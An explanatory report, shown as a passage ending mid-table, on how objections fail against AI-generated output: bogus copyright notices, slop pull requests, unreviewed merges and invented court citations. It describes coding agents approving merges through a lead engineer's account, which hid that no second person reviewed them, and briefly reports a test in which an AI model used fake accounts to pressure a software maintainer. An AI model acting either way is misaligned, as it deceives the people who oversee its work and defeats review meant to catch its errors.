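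The evidence about AI in fraudulent notices is thinner. Lumen's *What’s Behind The Unusual DMCA Notices From “Crowdstrike”?* appears alongside an account of a campaign to hide articles about a Russian Olympian. Lumen calls that campaign only "potentially automated", and someone could have produced its 180 identical notices by copying and pasting. Digital Camera World's *Fake copyright take-down notices are incredibly annoying for me as a photographer* covers research suggesting that criminals probably use AI to translate and format fake notices, which they send to account holders to spread malware. That research infers the use of AI and concerns a scam on users, so it provides little evidence about notices sent to platforms.

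WordPress.com, which hosts blogs, is the clearest example of a company receiving many bad copyright notices because of an AI product. It now rejects 86% of the notices it receives, according to AI Productivity's *WordPress.com Rejects 86% of DMCA Notices as AI-Powered Abuse Surges*, and has had particular trouble with Enforcity, an AI service that costs $29 a month. A customer who sent 100 notices a month would pay 29 cents for each, while WordPress.com would have to review all of them.

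The 86% does not measure how much of the abuse involves AI. WordPress.com has long been sceptical of notices, and only 27% of the 123,211 it has handled since 2014 led to a removal. Its rejection rate also can't be compared directly with YouTube's 6%, because YouTube's figure counts only likely false claims of ownership, while a host can reject a notice for other reasons, such as missing information. WordPress.com began contacting Enforcity about its notices in September 2025. Enforcity had stopped sending them by late January 2026 but soon resumed, saying it had refined its process.

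## Open-source projects and AI-written contributions

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software. A project usually keeps its code in a repository, a shared folder with a record of every change, often on GitHub. A stranger can propose a change by sending a pull request, but the change enters the code only if a maintainer merges it. If the maintainers do nothing, the change stays out, whereas a South African patent stays in force if nobody challenges it.

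### Approval and lazy consensus

Some projects reverse this default for certain decisions. The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, calls the arrangement "lazy consensus" and defines it as "silence gives assent". According to the foundation's *Decision-Making*, a developer announces a plan on a public mailing list, waits for objections, usually for 72 hours, and goes ahead if there are none.

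Lazy consensus can cover code changes, except in projects that have chosen a "review-then-commit" policy, where a change normally needs three votes in favour and none against. Under an older set of rules, the Apache Software Foundation's *PMC Voting Procedures*, developers made their changes first and had to undo a change only if a member of the project's management committee vetoed it.

Anyone may comment on a proposal, but as a rule only committee members have binding votes. One member's veto stops a code change, and nobody can overrule it. The veto is valid only if the member gives a technical reason, for example that the change opens a security hole or slows the program down. The older rules also required the member to help resolve the problem.

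These conditions discourage frivolous vetoes, but they also make an honest veto hard work. The member has to read the change, find the fault, explain it and perhaps help fix it, often as a volunteer, while everyone who uses the software benefits. Suppose developers announce 60 changes in three days and the committee has time to read 20. The other 40 go in unread, and the mailing list is as silent as if the committee had read and liked them. It reduces this risk that the people who use lazy consensus usually already have permission to change the code, and a stranger still has to persuade one of them to accept a change.

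Requiring approval before merging a change protects the code better, but it saves maintainers little work, because someone has to read the change to know whether to refuse it. When a company challenges a patent, it pays for its own search and a judge decides, but in a software project the same maintainer often has to notice the problem, object and decide. If the maintainer runs out of time, good changes wait along with the bad ones.

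### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

"AI slop" is the common name for low-quality material that people produce in bulk with AI. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. They found 1,959 with titles or labels containing terms such as "slop" and "ai spam", then removed 173 false matches by hand. The remaining 1,786 came from 1,074 people and went to 76 of the repositories.

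The first flagged pull request dates from July 2024. Maintainers flagged 62 pull requests opened in January 2026, 342 opened in May and 335 opened in July, when the data end. Two projects, transformers (a library for running AI models) and click (a toolkit for building command-line programs), received 42% of all flagged pull requests.

Only 14% of the senders' descriptions disclosed AI use, and another 2% of senders admitted it after a maintainer asked. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 contributions. They closed most of the rest quickly, half of them within about six hours, and only 4% of senders protested.

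Raskin and colleagues write that most of the pull requests got no stated reason, but their own count puts the number at 439, about a quarter. The most common reasons that maintainers gave, not counting automated messages, were these:

| Reason | All 76 projects | Without transformers and click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None stated | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
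| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Change had no value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Sender's profile | 82 | 68 |

More than three-quarters of the unexplained cases came from the two busiest projects. The researchers suspect fatigue, although a project may also have a policy of not replying or discuss such cases in private. An Apache committee member must give a reason to veto a change, but a maintainer can decline to merge one without explanation.

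The typical pull request flagged as slop had one commit (one recorded set of changes) and touched two files, the same as the typical one in a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools. Maintainers merged about 85% of those older pull requests. A reviewer therefore can't identify slop by its size and has to read the changes.

The total of 1,786 is a lower bound on the slop these repositories received. Many maintainers close a bad pull request without calling it "slop", and the search would miss these. Some pull requests also disappear, as seven did between the search and the manual analysis. The rise during 2026 is less certain than the total, since part of it may only reflect more maintainers adopting the word. Human beginners may also have written a few of the flagged changes.

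The study can't show how many bad changes got into the code, because a maintainer who mistakes a bad change for a good one merges it without a label, and it never enters the data. The very low merge rate shows, unsurprisingly, that maintainers rarely accept what they have called slop. It doesn't measure how often projects merge AI-written code that nobody has reviewed.

### The work of reviewing

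The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, published a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers in October 2026. The software company Red Hat sponsored it. According to the foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, 59% of maintainers had seen contributions grow since the rise of generative AI. They estimated that slop made up 25% of incoming pull requests overall and 31% in large projects.

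The survey responses are impressions from a small sample, and people with overflowing queues may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the responses are hard to reconcile with a study that found slop in fewer than 1% of repositories, unless most maintainers who receive slop never label it. The survey probably describes how the problem feels to the people who have it, and the labels probably miss much of it.

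Carter reports in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that 64% of maintainers of large projects said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. Submissions often looked clean at first but turned out to lack proper tests or to ignore how the rest of the program worked. Burnout has replaced code quality as the main worry in these projects.

AI also helps maintainers. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that three in four maintainers use AI to vet contributions, and that users estimate it saves them about half of their coding time and over 40% of their reviewing time. The total reviewing work can still rise. If contributors spend the same hours as before but write twice as many changes, and each review takes 60% as long, reviewers have 20% more work. New contributors and bad submissions add to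 that increase.

In November 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes, who had long reviewed memory-management code for Linux, stopped reviewing it except in the areas he maintains. This code controls which program gets which part of the computer's memory, so mistakes in it can affect everything else. Stoakes said slop was about half of what he saw, "if not more", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. In his message to other developers, which TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down* quotes, he blamed the overall volume of AI-generated work. Other maintainers still approve changes to the code he no longer reviews, but one fewer expert will look for reasons to object to them.

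Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, was more cheerful that month. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that he thought the worst of the flood might be over. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that he credited AI-written fixes with most of the progress in the latest version. Both men may be right, because useful fixes need a reviewer as much as useless ones do.

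Wider evidence suggests that much AI-written code is acceptable. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that, across a million repositories, the share of pull requests naming an AI agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The share of these pull requests that projects rejected fell over the same period. Lower rejection could mean better code or more hurried review, and the count leaves out pull requests that didn't credit the agent.

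### The end of curl's bug bounty

A bug bounty pays people to find security flaws in software, including in code that a project has already accepted, so it rewards objectors. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ran a bounty for six years and paid out $86,000. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the bounty in January 2026. By 2025, about 20% of the reports were AI-generated, and each took hours to check, according to *AI's hidden tax on open source maintainers* (2026). The share of reports that described a real flaw had dropped below 5%, according to daily.dev's *Is AI Overwhelming Open Source?*.

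If 5% of reports are valid, maintainers read 20 for each real flaw. At two hours per report, they spend 40 hours, 38 of them on false alarms. With a hypothetical reward of $1,000, each report is worth an average of $50 to its sender, which is too little for a day's work but plenty for a few minutes with a chatbot. Senders faced no further penalty for a false report.

By April 2026 Stenberg said that curl had stopped getting slop reports and was receiving more and more good ones, nearly all written with AI's help. Ending the payments may explain why the bad reports stopped, but not why good ones increased. Better AI models, or more careful use of them, probably contributed to the improvement. If so, curl's experience is weaker evidence for abolishing rewards than it first appears.

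### GitHub's limits on pull requests

GitHub responded to maintainers' complaints with a cap, announced in GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). A project chooses how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. Someone who reaches the cap can't open another until one is merged or closed. Pull requests from a user's AI agent count towards that user's limit, but drafts don't, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August 2026 an organisation can set one limit for all its repositories (GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026)).

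The maintainers quoted in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* like the limits. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, had struggled with enthusiastic users who each sent many near-identical changes. A limit suits that problem well and also makes contributors decide which of their changes most deserve a reviewer's time. But GitHub chose the quotations and has not published figures on how much slop the limits stop.

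Judging by the numbers from Raskin and colleagues, a cap on pull requests per person would probably stop only a modest share of AI-written contributions. Even a lifetime limit of one per person would have blocked only 35 of the 291 flagged pull requests to click (12%), which came from 256 people. For transformers, where 298 people sent 454, the same limit would have blocked 34%. GitHub's limit is much looser because it counts only open pull requests. If a maintainer closes one after six hours, the sender can open another that afternoon.

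GitHub acknowledges that the cap doesn't stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of projects at once, and is looking at ways to catch people who do this. The cap also doesn't change the basic incentive, because the first bad pull request to each project still takes the sender almost no effort.

### Bans and disclosure

About one project in ten bans AI-assisted contributions, according to Zorz, and about a third formally allow them. Codeberg, a nonprofit alternative to GitHub, bans AI-generated contributions in its terms of service, and Flathub refuses AI-coded apps. The drawing tool tldraw automatically closes all outside pull requests, including those written without AI.

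A ban gives the maintainer a quick answer, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of AI-written contributions. The project click, which has the second-highest count in the Raskin study, has rejected contributions because it allows no generative AI. The ban may have led its maintainers to label more pull requests, so the high count doesn't mean that the ban failed, though it does show that many people ignored the rule or never read it.

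Bans also give contributors a reason to hide their use of AI, since a project that would refuse their work if they admitted it may review the work if they don't. Maintainers can rarely prove that AI was used. They cited an AI's signature or a message it had left in the code in only seven cases, compared with 117 where the work just looked AI-generated. About one contributor in five never mentions using AI, even though many projects allow it. A survey by the CNCF (2026), the Linux Foundation's arm for cloud software, suggests that maintainers will accept AI-written code but want to know about it so they can decide how closely to review it.

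Linux has moved in the opposite direction from the bans. In July 2026 Torvalds said that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that in October the maintainers decided to drop a rule requiring an "Assisted-by" tag on AI-assisted changes. They still want contributors to disclose AI use, but in the cover letter that accompanies a set of changes instead of in the permanent record of each change.

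*Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post by LPAR, objects that when serious defects turn up later, it will be hard to find out whether AI wrote the faulty code. That overstates the loss, because cover letters remain in the public mailing-list archives. Still, although reviewers get the disclosure before they accept a change, anyone who wants to check all the AI-written parts of Linux three years from now will have to reconstruct the list from old emails.

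### Judging the sender

A maintainer who can't read every contribution may look at who sent it. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (2026), Neil, a maintainer, describes three pull requests from a stranger who had done almost nothing on GitHub since late 2018. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had corrected spelling and grammar in the code's comments, and the corrections were right and harmless. Neil closed all three pull requests without comment because he thought the sender wanted to improve their GitHub profile and had no interest in the project.

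Alex Gaynor, who maintains cryptography software, by contrast doesn't care whether AI wrote a pull request, only whether it is any good. This is fairer to the contributor and is what substantive review is supposed to mean. But the maintainer has to read the work first, which Neil was trying to avoid. Even three correct typo fixes take time to review, and accepting them may invite thirty more.

Judging by reputation hurts honest newcomers most, because they have none. In the Linux Foundation survey, 71% of maintainers agreed that AI makes it easier to start contributing, so projects could be turning people away just as more of them become able to help. Raskin and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues in which merge rates fell in 2025, and fell further for one-time contributors than for others. Those contributors may have sent worse work, or maintainers may have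 trusted them less. Employers on Freelancer could still check a worker's past jobs, but a project has no record of its own for someone who has never contributed to it.

Reputation is also easy to misread. GitHub plans to let contributors past the limit automatically if they have an old enough account, belong to the organisation or have had a pull request merged in the same project before. Neil's stranger would have done well on the first test, with an account at least seven years old. Correcting a typo is about the easiest way to pass the third, which gives maintainers a new reason to refuse typo fixes. Some projects instead require an existing member to vouch for each newcomer. This is harder to fake, but it favours people who already know a member.

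Fake identities make all of these tests less reliable. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which an AI model used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. Maintainers in that position may think several people disagree with them when all the objections come from one AI system.

An easier test might be to ask the sender a question. Jonathan Corbet, a Linux developer, describes a newcomer who sent a large batch of machine-generated documentation for the memory-management code. Reviewers asked sharp questions and never got an answer. Corbet remarks that in the past, someone who had written that many pages by hand would have made some effort to defend them. A newcomer with no history can pass this test by replying, and the maintainer doesn't need to read the rest until they do. The test will not work for long against agents that can answer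 as fluently as they write, as Flathub's volunteers have already found.

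## Code merged without a person's review

Companies that write their own software want someone to read each change, even though they seldom have to reject code from strangers. On GitHub, an administrator can enforce this by protecting the *main branch*, the shared version of the code from which the company builds its product. GitHub then blocks a pull request from being merged until an account other than the author's has approved it and the automated tests have passed.

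### What an approval records

When a reviewer clicks "approve", GitHub stores the account, the time, the verdict and the version of the code. The merge rule depends only on those fields, so it is a formal check on the review, like the South African patent office's check of the inventor's name. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, point out that a thorough review and a 30-second "Looks Good To Me" are identical in GitHub's event logs.

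A project can have GitHub cancel an approval whenever the author adds another change, so that nobody can get a harmless draft approved and then swap in something else. But GitHub can't confirm that the reviewer read any version of the code.

An AI can also be the reviewer. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let the company's AI assistant give approvals that count towards the required number. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. The record shows that Copilot gave the approval, but if an AI agent works through a person's account, only the person's name appears.

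### Approvals from the lead's account

Bashi AI, a London startup, makes software that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. Its engineering team consists of the technical lead, Adam Manji, and two engineers. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while preparing for a security audit. Manji ran many agents at once, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account. Some wrote code, and another read the engineers' pull requests, confirmed that the tests had passed and submitted approvals.

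From 3 to 16 October 2026, the company merged 263 changes into its main branch, not counting a bot's routine updates. Manji checked GitHub's records and found a valid approval and a passing test for every one. Manji then searched the agents' saved session transcripts for the commands that had submitted the approvals. For 71 of the merges (27%), the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted through the lead's account. In 57 of those cases, the change also carried an agent's markers, so agents had built it and submitted the approval, while GitHub showed one colleague approving another's work.

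All 71 changes met the rule because the lead's account was not the author's. The rule was meant to have a second person examine each change and refuse it if necessary. A separate account is good evidence of a second person only if no other person or AI uses it.

Manji made some merge decisions personally and had an agent pass them on, but left others to agents with instructions to review critically. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now work out how many of the 71 changes were merged without a person's decision. The number could be anything from none to all 71.

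The two engineers approved the other 192 merged pull requests, 185 of which Manji's agents had opened. Agents may also have done much of the reviewing. One engineer said that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review, and then the engineer checked their findings and decided. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, this engineer answered 3 out of 5 and the other answered 4.

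Some of the reviewing was valuable. One engineer found a test that had passed in GitHub's automated run but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. Both engineers said that review helped most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data. Reapproving a pull request after an update that left the change itself untouched took "close to zero effort".

The approval field also cannot hold a condition. On 16 October an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests, provided the team fixed a figure that could otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix.

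Manji's study covers one small firm, and its main result comes from two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to describe, wrote the paper with Claude's help and managed the two engineers whose answers it reports. The count of 71 is more reliable than the other findings because it comes from GitHub's records and saved commands. Manji checked 15 of the matched approvals by hand, and all were right. A technical lead also has little to gain from exaggerating a weakness in the firm's controls just before an audit. But the study gives no reason to think that 27% is typical of other companies.

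### What an auditor could find out

Bashi was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its customers' data. The audit standard expects companies to authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way. It does not insist on a second reviewer, but Bashi had chosen to offer GitHub approvals as its evidence. Manji sets out what that evidence can and cannot establish:

| Auditor's question | What GitHub shows | What remains unknown |
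| --- | --- | --- |
| Who approved the change? | The account and the time | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| Is the approved version the merged one? | Both versions | How much of it anyone read |
| Did the tests pass first? | The result and its timing | What the tests covered at the time |
| Who merged the change? | The account and the time | Whether a person or an agent did it, and on whose instruction |

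By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the product that customers use, so they would fall within the audit. Manji expects an auditor to assume the lead had approved them. The agents' transcripts would show otherwise, but they were on Manji's own machine, and Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days. An auditor who arrived six months later would find no transcripts unless the company had saved them. Manji cannot say who decided on any particular merge, so the auditor couldn't find out by asking Manji either.

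Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts and having GitHub count only approvals from a list of people. Three days after the study ended, Bashi had not done this, but it planned to do so before the audit and to disclose the approvals that agents had submitted. Separate accounts would let an auditor see who had approved each change. A person could still approve a change on an agent's advice without reading it, so the company would also have to say what an approval is supposed to mean.

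### How often projects skip review

Nobody knows how many companies work as Bashi did, because their code is private. Researchers have instead counted reviews in public repositories, and their results seem to disagree. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no review on 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests. In repositories with both AI-written and human-written pull requests in their data, 29% of the AI-written ones had no review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones.

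Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied 2,860 repositories. On average, a project merged 34.5% of its AI-written pull requests and 30.5% of its human-written ones without human review.

Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a review. The last row of this table adds together two of Agarwal and colleagues' categories:

| Study and sample | What counts as unreviewed | AI-written | Human-written |
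| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duma, all AI-written pull requests | No comment from a person or a bot | 61% | Not compared |
| Duma, repositories with both kinds | No comment from a person or a bot | 29% | 35% |
| Duma, repositories with both kinds | No comment from a person | 70% | 69% |
| Agarwal, merged pull requests | No human review | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Agarwal, merged pull requests | Nobody took part except the author or the person who ran the agent | 75% | 52% |

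Duma and colleagues count a bot's comment as a review. Bots reviewed many of the AI-written pull requests, which is why these appear to get slightly more review than human-written ones. Without the bots' reviews, the two groups get nearly the same amount of review.

The 61% is high because of the repositories that have no human-written pull requests in the data. Subtracting the mixed repositories leaves 23,980 AI-written pull requests, of which 74% had no review. Some of these may come from people who work alone with an agent and have no colleague to ask. Chung and Hassan, who use nearly the same data, found that about 70% of the pull requests they analysed came from OpenAI's coding tools. About three-quarters of those were merged without a recorded review, whereas 90% of the pull requests from GitHub's Copilot had one. The 61% therefore depends heavily on how the users of one company's tools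 worked.

The data is also rather old, with more than nine in ten of its pull requests dating from April to September 2025. Agarwal and colleagues followed their projects until February 2026. Across all merged AI-written pull requests, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%. The share for human-written pull requests stayed near 14%.

The 34.5% is much higher than 12% because it covers the whole period and gives every project equal weight. If one project merges ten AI-written changes and reviews none, while another merges 990 and reviews them all, the average of the two projects' unreviewed rates is 50%, but only 1% of all the changes are unreviewed.

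Projects seem to have been selective about which changes they merged without review. Among the projects that merged some changes unreviewed, the rate of unreviewed merges for AI-written changes was 69% for tests but 25% for bug fixes. That makes sense if a bad test is less dangerous than a bad fix, although a bad test can later let a bad fix through.

AI-written and human-written code differ most in who reviews it. In 40% of AI-written pull requests, the person who ran the agent was the only human involved. In human-written ones, the author was the only human involved in 21.5%. Whether this means AI-written code gets less review depends on whether the agent is considered an author or a tool. If the agent is the author, the person who ran it is a second reader, and 65.5% of AI-written pull requests had a second reader, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is a tool, that person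 is checking their own work, and only about 25% of AI-written pull requests had an independent reader.

For a merge rule meant to bring in a second person, the agent is better treated as a tool, because the person who requested the change wants it merged and may still hold any misunderstanding that went into the request. GitHub takes a similar approach with its own coding agent and doesn't count that person's approval towards the required reviews.

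Humans were already merging code without anyone else's approval. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow software, compares agents' and humans' pull requests in the same repositories. Projects merged 61% of the humans' pull requests that nobody else had approved, and the author merged 88% of those. Projects merged only 12% of agents' unapproved pull requests. In the crewAI project, the same code deletion was merged when it came from a human's account but stalled when it came from a bot's. A team whose agents use people's accounts may lose that extra caution toward agents' code without noticing.

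### Whether silence means nobody looked

Someone may have reviewed a pull request carefully even if it has no comments. Maintainers can read a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting, or discuss it on a call. Duma and colleagues acknowledge this, but count approvals without comments as unreviewed because they couldn't distinguish the cases in their data.

A pull request can also have human comments without having been carefully reviewed. Duma and colleagues count remarks such as "thanks" as human review, along with detailed criticism. In the mixed repositories, about 26% of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. Someone who writes "fix this" may have read the code closely or may be passing on an automated warning.

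Agents that post through people's accounts cause another error. Chung and Hassan found that automated accounts carried out only 54 merges, 0.24% of the total, and that a person had completed a review before 33 of them. They conclude that people still hold almost all authority over merging. But they identify agents by account type and name, so they would have counted all of Bashi's 71 merges as human. Their result is therefore good evidence about which accounts merge code, but weaker evidence about who decides to merge it.

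So the rates in the table could be too high or too low. Changes over time are somewhat more informative, since silent reading alone is unlikely to explain a fall from over 50% to 12%. Longer merge times also suggest that people began to take more care. Agarwal and colleagues report that the median AI-written pull request waited about 20 minutes to be merged in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026, although some of that wait was surely queueing. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends can be real if more changes get a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely.

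### Who can object after the merge

Once a change is in the main branch, it stays there unless someone finds a reason to take it out. Colleagues are best placed to object because they have the right to, and undoing a recent change is usually easy. But they need a reason to look at the change again, and they are busy with newer ones.

Anthropic merges too many code changes for people to read them all. Anthropic (2026) reports merging around 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. Spending five minutes on each of a day's 30,000 changes would occupy more than 300 people full-time.

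The Claude Code team now aims for the least human review time "that doesn't raise reverts or incidents", according to Wang (2026) in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. A revert undoes a merged change, and an incident is a failure in the running product. This target is sensible for faults that people notice, but it is close to reviewing only when someone objects, because a fault that nobody notices adds to neither count. Willison (2026) reports from a conversation with two team members that the team still reviews critical changes by hand.

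Colleagues also notice less if they don't know the code. Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Few people could hold a whole large program in their heads before AI, but each part usually had an author who remembered writing it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, and the 47% may include teams where a person reads the code too.

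Users can object to problems they notice, such as a crash or a missing button. If the software is open source, they and outside security researchers can also read the code, sometimes years after the merge. Bashi's customers can't see its code. Auditors can ask for the company's records, but they mainly check whether it followed its own procedure, and they may not do so until months later.

Suppose an AI agent changes a lender's software so that it ignores the brackets accountants put around negative numbers. A £2 million loss now appears as a £2 million profit. The tests pass because none of them includes a loss, and another agent approves the change through a manager's account. Nothing crashes, so no colleague has a reason to reopen the code. The borrower might spot the mistake but benefits from it. An analyst could compare the figure with the original accounts, but the lender bought the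 software to save her that work. An auditor would find a valid approval and a passing test. If the borrower defaults, the lender will have reason to investigate, but it will already have paid out the loan.

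## Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers and litigants have filed thousands of citations to court decisions that do not exist, even though the opponent in a contested lawsuit is well placed to object. The opponent receives a copy of every filing, has the right to answer it, and may lose the case if the judge believes it. Most opponents also have a lawyer, who is paid to find fault with the other side's claims. Software projects and app stores rarely have anyone so well placed to object.

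A citation gives the name of an earlier case and usually the volume and page where anyone can read it. The court's clerk checks that a filing names its lawsuit, has a signature and comes with any fee due, but doesn't look up the citations. In American federal courts, anyone who signs a filing vouches under Rule 11 that its claims are supported by existing law or by a reasonable argument for changing it.

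Judges have to apply the law correctly even when both sides get it wrong, so a judge or an assistant should read the important cases before ruling. That can be the last chance to catch a fake citation. In 2025 a special master, whom a court had appointed to handle part of a lawsuit, found some of the authorities in a brief persuasive, looked them up, and discovered that they did not exist. He told the firms responsible to pay $31,100 and admitted that he had almost put the bogus material in an order, according to LawNext (2025).

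The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers had a limited research subscription and used ChatGPT instead, which invented at least six decisions. When the airline and the judge questioned these decisions, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the fake decisions. This summary comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept since April 2025.

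### Why opponents miss fakes

An opponent who finds invented cases can discredit the other side and sometimes recover legal fees for the work. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an Oregon appeal in which the court awarded just over $8,000 in legal fees to the side that had found the invented cases. In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a New York case, a company's lawyer ignored an opponent's warning about false citations and then filed more AI-generated material. The judge entered judgment against the company.

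Courts have awarded nothing to opponents who failed to notice invented citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found the fake citations itself and fined the lawyer who filed them $10,000. The fine was payable to the court because the opposing lawyers hadn't noticed the problem until the court raised it. In another case, a defendant objected only after two other defendants had exposed the fake citations, and the judge refused its request for fees.

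Appeal judges have started to complain when lawyers fail to point out invented citations in an opponent's brief. In *Landberg v. City of New York* (2026), the judges found at least three apparently fictitious cases and ten misrepresentations in the brief of a woman who had tripped on a loose brick. Neither the landowner's lawyer nor the city's had pointed these out. The city's lawyer explained that she had focused on the part of the brief that concerned the city. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, which describes the hearing, notes that lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about but do not have to investigate every filing by an opponent.

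Her explanation is that looking up every citation costs the client money, and a lawyer who expects to win anyway may see little point in it. (Both defendants in *Landberg* did win.) When there are several defendants, each can also hope that another will check the citations.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without lawyers, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). On 12 October, the legal data company Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 (59%) came from people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

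People without lawyers have also become more common in court. *Pro Se Automation* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that their share of non-prisoner federal civil cases held steady at about 11% before rising to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Lawyers who get caught tend to work alone or in small firms, which accounted for about 90% of the 114 American cases that Pfefferkorn examined in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* Large firms do it too. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prominent firms, apologised to a bankruptcy court after its opponents found errors in an emergency motion.

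The database has no column for who found the error. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that opposing lawyers often find the errors and judges sometimes do, but nobody has published a breakdown for the whole database.

Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. To be counted, an invented citation therefore has to be noticed, reach a judge and appear in a written decision that Charlotin can find. There may be no decision if an opponent points out the false citation and the other side quietly withdraws it, and there won't be one if nobody notices it.

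Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". That is a fair reading of the number of errors caught, but that number doesn't show how many there were. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. This estimate is uncertain, since one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. If AI use is anywhere near that common, most AI-assisted filings contain no invented cases, many invented cases go unnoticed, or both.

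The quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Some of that fall may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and late November, more than he had logged for the fourth quarter so far, so he was evidently still finding earlier cases. But he would have to find another 86 cases from the third quarter for it to match the first.

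Charlotin mainly credits better AI models for the decline, but Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Who Checks the Citations?*. They asked eight successive default models of free ChatGPT to draft the same 92 legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. About 25% of the citations from early models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best model, from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The experiment ended before the decline began, so Charlotin may still be right about the models people used in 2026.

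The errors may have become harder to see. AI-written briefs sometimes cite a real case for a point it doesn't support, or cite one that a higher court has since overturned. An opponent who only checks that the case exists will miss both errors.

### *Shahid v. Esaam*

In Georgia, a trial judge failed to catch two invented cases, and they ended up in a court order. The dispute began when Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, a method for people whose whereabouts are unknown. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023, Shahid asked it to reopen the case, arguing that she had moved to Texas and that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her.

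The trial court denied Shahid's request in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. In the appeals court's opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Judge Watkins notes that the order "purports to have been prepared by" the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch. American trial judges often have one side draft an order for them to sign. Lynch had cited the same two cases in her response to Shahid's request, so they were probably carried over into her draft order and missed by the judge who signed it. The appeals court made no finding about how the cases got into the order, because it does not hear evidence.

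| Step | Who could object | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lynch responds to the request to reopen | Shahid's side; the judge | The response cites seven cases, none of which appears to exist |
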